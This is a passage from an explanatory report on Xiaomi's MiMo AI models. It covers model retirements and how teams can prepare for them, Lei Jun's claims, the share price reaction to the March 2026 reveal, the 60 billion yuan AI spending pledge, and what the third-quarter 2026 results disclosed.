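Xiaomi changed the default speech voice to Bingtang in China and Mia elsewhere, so an app's voice could have changed overnight. It first scheduled the switch for June 18, then postponed it to June 27.

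### Planning for the next retirement

A team that depends on one of these models should keep a few dozen of its own tasks with results it can check, and run them on each new version while the old one is still available. V2-Pro and V2.5-Pro overlapped for 39 days, and V2.5-Pro and V2.6-Pro for 22. After each overlap, Xiaomi's API sends requests for the old model to the new one, so a team can no longer compare the two there.

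The software should keep the model's name in a single setting and set every other option explicitly, so that a changed default has no effect. It should also record the model name and date with each result. Xiaomi announces retirements by text message, email and on its website, but a team is likely to miss the messages if the account belongs to an employee who has left. If a second model has already passed the same tests, the team can switch to it at short notice.

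Open weights help keep a model available, but they don't oblige anyone to keep hosting it. In *Novita AI's LLM Serverless Model Deprecation Notice (2026)*, the hosting company gave customers seven days to stop using V2-Flash, whose weights are public. In late November, OpenRouter still had pages for V2-Flash and V2-Pro but listed no price for either. It still listed a price for V2.5-Pro, a month after Xiaomi had retired that model. Another host may be running the published weights, but the price is the same as Xiaomi's old one and could be out of date.

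If a process must not change at all, the team needs its own copy of the weights, which teams that built on V2-Pro could not get. The V2.5-Pro weights take up about a terabyte, which is cheap to store, and the team can wait to rent the expensive chips until it needs them.

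## Judging Lei Jun's remarks and the rise in Xiaomi's shares

On March 19, 2026, the day after the reveal, Xiaomi's shares rose as much as 5.8% in Hong Kong and closed 3.4% higher, while the market fell by about 2%. The model launch probably caused much of that gain, but the shares lost all of it the next day. Between the rise and the fall, Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, announced prices for a new car and a plan to spend at least 60 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) on AI.

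### What Lei said about the models

In a social media post about MiMo-V2-Pro that Thursday, Lei wrote that Xiaomi had kept a fairly low profile in AI but might progress faster than people expected, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi launches trillion parameter large model Mimo V2 Pro*. The newspaper also reported that Xiaomi would spend more than HK$16 billion on AI in 2026. Other reports give the 16 billion figure in yuan, which is about HK$18 billion.

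Lei also spoke in Beijing that evening, at the launch of the new version of Xiaomi's SU7 electric sedan. Park and Baptista of Reuters quoted him as saying that developers around the world credited the model with "a high IQ, also a high EQ" and with fast, accurate work. He added that the MiMo team's average age was 25, and that more than half its members had doctorates or came from Peking University or Tsinghua University. RTHK's *Xiaomi to take 60b yuan plunge into 'new-era' AI* (2026) reports that he also spoke of a "new era" to which all companies needed to adapt.

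His praise for the model adds little to the evidence about its quality, since he didn't name the developers or cite a test.

### How much of the 60 billion yuan was new

Lei promised the money over three years. The AFP report in The Standard said he hadn't specified what it was for, but the Chinese news site Huanqiu listed large models, AI applications and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). Xiaomi has not said how much of the money will go to the MiMo team.

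Lei had made a broader pledge a week earlier at China's annual political meetings, where he said Xiaomi would spend 200 billion yuan on core technology over five years, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi to Double Core Tech Investment in Next Five Years*.

| Spending | Amount (yuan) | Period | Average per year (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core technology, past | 105 billion | Past five years | 21 billion |
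| Core technology, planned | 200 billion | Next five years | 40 billion |
| AI, planned | At least 60 billion | Next three years | 20 billion |
| AI, planned for 2026 | Over 16 billion | One year | 16 billion |

On average, Xiaomi plans to spend almost as much on AI each year as it recently spent on all its core technology. But the 60 billion can't simply be added to the 200 billion it had already announced. That earlier plan focuses on AI, chips and operating systems, so it probably includes much of the same spending.

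Park and Baptista described the 16 billion as a previously announced budget for AI research, which Lei said Xiaomi had exceeded. Huanqiu and The Standard said the 16 billion covered research and capital spending, which would include computing equipment. Their version is more specific and probably right. If 2026 is the first of the three years and Xiaomi spends exactly 16 billion, it will have to average 22 billion in each of the next two, 38% more than in 2026.

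### The share price on March 19

Xiaomi's shares closed at HK$35.14 on Wednesday, March 18. A price record from the financial data company etnet (2026) shows they opened at HK$36.06 on Thursday and reached HK$37.18, which accounts for the 5.8% rise. By 3:41 p.m. they were at HK$36.30.

Xiaomi's shares closed at HK$36.32 on Thursday, 3.4% above Wednesday's close. That price is calculated from AASTOCKS's *HSI Closes Down 223 Pts as BABA/ XIAOMI Subtract*, which reports that the shares fell HK$3.12 on Friday to HK$33.20.

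The Hang Seng Index, Hong Kong's main share index, fell 2.02% on Thursday to close at 25,500, and the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 2.19% to close at 4,996. RTHK's *HK stocks joins regional retreat at Israel escalation* (2026) attributed the decline to the escalating conflict with Iran. It also reported that shares in the internet company Tencent fell nearly 7% after the company announced higher AI investment.

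### Subtracting the market's move

A share's price reflects news about the company and news that affects every company. Economists separate the two by estimating what the share would have done on an ordinary day with the same market, then subtracting that from what it did:

excess return = share's return − β × index's return

β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the index. With a β of 1, Xiaomi's excess return against the tech index was

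3.4 − (−2.2) = 5.6 percentage points.

Xiaomi beat the Hang Seng Index by 5.4 points. A β of 0.5 would reduce the first figure to 4.5 points and a β of 1.5 would raise it to 6.6, so Xiaomi did much better than the market in either case.

The tech index is also distorted, because it includes Xiaomi itself and Tencent, which fell for company-specific reasons. If each made up 8% of the index, the other companies would have fallen by about 2.3%, almost the same as the whole index, so the two distortions nearly cancel out.

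| | Xiaomi | Hang Seng | Hang Seng Tech | Xiaomi minus tech index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 19 | +3.4% | −2.0% | −2.2% | +5.6 points |
| March 20 | −8.6% | −0.9% | −2.5% | −6.1 points |
| Both days | −5.5% | −2.9% | −4.6% | −0.9 points |

By Friday's close, Xiaomi had done slightly worse than the tech index since the reveal.

### Other possible causes of Thursday's rise

The timing helps to separate the model's effect on the shares from that of the spending pledge. AFP reported that Lei made the pledge late on Thursday, and the Hong Kong market closes at 4 p.m., so the pledge can't explain Thursday's gain. Xiaomi revealed the model before trading opened that morning. At midday, AASTOCKS's *HSI Dives 432 Pts at Midday as TENCENT Slides* linked the release to a 4.3% rise in Xiaomi's shares.

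The car launch is harder to rule out. Xiaomi had already published pre-sale prices for the new SU7, and some investors may have bought shares hoping for good news that evening. Attacks on oil and gas facilities had also pushed up energy prices, which can make electric cars more attractive. BYD, a large Chinese maker of electric cars, was up 1.3% at midday. Xiaomi was ahead of BYD by 3.0 percentage points at that time, compared with 5.9 points ahead of the tech index.

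General enthusiasm for AI is a less likely explanation, because shares in two other Chinese model developers were down at midday on Thursday, Zhipu (listed as Knowledge Atlas) by 8.3% and MiniMax by 11.8%. Both had risen by almost a fifth on Wednesday (Husna, 2026, *Hang Seng Under Pressure at Finish*), so some of the fall was investors taking profits. Comparing Xiaomi only with those two companies would therefore exaggerate the effect of its launch.

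Xiaomi's shares also make large moves without a model launch. On Monday, March 16, they were up 5% shortly before noon, two days before the public knew that Xiaomi had made Hunter Alpha. Thursday's excess return of 5.6 points suggests that the reveal lifted the shares, but one day isn't enough to measure the effect precisely. A careful study would compare that return with the shares' usual daily excess returns over several months.

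### Why the shares fell on Friday

AASTOCKS mentioned both of Thursday evening's announcements when it reported Friday's 8.6% fall in Xiaomi's shares. Investors learned of them at about the same time, so the share price can't show which mattered more.

Xiaomi set the car prices 6,000 to 10,000 yuan below the pre-sale prices, according to AASTOCKS. Reports conflict on how they compare with the previous model's prices. Zhang (2026), in *Xiaomi to Invest Over USD8.7 Billion in AI During Next Three Years*, wrote that each version was 4,000 yuan cheaper than its predecessor, while the investment research firm Dolphin Research said each was 4,000 yuan more expensive. Dolphin is right, because the standard SU7 cost 215,900 yuan when it went on sale in 2024 and the new one costs 219,900. The new cars therefore cost more than the old ones but less than Xiaomi had led buyers to expect.

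Dolphin also expected the cheapest version to make up a larger share of sales, which would lower the average price. Xiaomi sold 258,164 SU7s in 2025. At that volume, charging 6,000 to 10,000 yuan less per car would reduce annual revenue by about 1.5 to 2.6 billion yuan. The AI plan is much larger, averaging 20 billion yuan a year, although investors already knew about some of it.

Tencent's fall the day before suggests that investors were wary of AI spending. But Xiaomi's shares had just risen against a falling market, and some holders probably sold to take profits.

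### The next few weeks

The shares kept falling, to HK$31.00 on Monday, March 23, their lowest price since December 2024, according to Trading Economics' *Xiaomi Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026). That was 11.8% below the close before the reveal. The same day, Xiaomi spent about HK$100 million buying back shares at HK$31.80 to HK$32.08, according to Zhitong's *On March 23rd, XIAOMI-W spent HKD 99.9949 million* (2026).

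The tech index also kept falling. It closed at 4,761 on March 26, according to RTHK's *HK, region slip amid fog over direction of conflict* (2026), and at 4,690 on March 30, according to Longport's *Hong Kong Stocks Close*. By then it had lost 8.2% since March 18. Xiaomi's shares had fallen by more than that within three trading days, though the dates don't match closely enough to calculate the exact difference. On April 13 the shares reached another low, HK$30.46.

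These later prices are increasingly weak evidence about Hunter Alpha. Xiaomi published its 2025 results on March 24, which gave investors a full year of phone, car and appliance sales to consider. The fall doesn't prove that investors changed their minds about the model, but the launch didn't bring a lasting rise in the share price.

### A new source of value or a cost

Optimists expect better models to make Xiaomi's devices more useful and its services more profitable. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Xiaomi planned to build the models into its phones, cars and home products. Park and Baptista described a second hope, shared across the Chinese industry, that agents could bring in revenue even where competition has driven down chatbot prices, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots.

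Dolphin was more cautious, noting that free access had helped the model's usage ranking. OpenRouter's figures for April 13–19, after the free offer had ended, roughly show how far paid use was from covering the cost. If 94% of that week's 1.15 trillion tokens were input, as with Hunter Alpha, the launch prices would bring in about $1.3 million a week without caching, or $0.6 million with 80% of the input cached. That is $31 million to $67 million a year, or between 1% and 3% of the 16 billion yuan planned for 2026. Sales through Xiaomi's own API would add to this, but they would have to be more than thirty times as large to cover the budget.

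Xiaomi therefore needs much of the return to come from its other businesses. Its internet services, such as advertising and apps, had revenue of 9.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 73.8%. To earn an extra 20 billion yuan of gross profit a year at that margin, their revenue would have to grow by about 71%. Xiaomi had 772 million monthly users in September, so that is about 35 yuan ($5) more revenue per user each year. This is a lot to expect from software that people often get for free, though it isn't impossible, especially if AI also helps Xiaomi sell more phones and cars.

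### What Xiaomi's 2026 results disclosed

Xiaomi published its third-quarter results on November 24. According to *小米Q3财报出炉* (杨, 2026), it spent 27.4 billion yuan on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, 16.5% more than a year earlier, and over 30% of that went to AI. AI research therefore cost at least 8.2 billion yuan, and at the same rate it would cost about 11 billion for the full year. To meet Lei's target, Xiaomi would need about 5 billion more to come from capital spending.

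Xiaomi may well meet the "over 30%" figure, because it is only a minimum. But outsiders can't check, since the company doesn't report capital spending on AI separately. The division that includes cars and AI made 2.3 billion yuan of capital investment in the third quarter, and some of that presumably went into car production.

Xiaomi disclosed even less about AI income. In *1072亿元，小米集团最新“成绩单”出炉！卢伟冰谈内存涨价，透露具身机器人聚焦三大方向*, 杨 (2026) reports that Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said API use and AI-related revenue had both kept growing in the third quarter, but that he gave no figures. Xiaomi's accounts show revenue of 23.9 billion yuan for the cars and AI division, including 22.7 billion from cars. If Xiaomi counts API sales in that division, they came to at most about 1.2 billion yuan, and probably much less, because the remainder may include other products and services. AI research alone cost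 about 2.8 billion yuan in the quarter if its share was 30%.

The results were poor overall. Adjusted net profit, which excludes items such as changes in the value of investments, fell 57% to 4.9 billion yuan. Yicai's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026) attributes this mainly to stronger competition and the cost of components such as memory chips. The 68% in its title is the fall in net profit before those adjustments.

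AI spending explains little of the decline from the year before. Adjusted profit fell by about 6.4 billion yuan, while total research spending rose by only about 0.2 billion. The AI budget was still large relative to profit. Without the 2.8 billion yuan spent on AI research, adjusted profit would have been more than 50% higher, before accounting for tax.

In August, the shares rose 4.8% to HK$27.44, according to Webull, after second-quarter results that included a better phone margin than the market had expected. They were still 22% below their price on the day Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha as its own.
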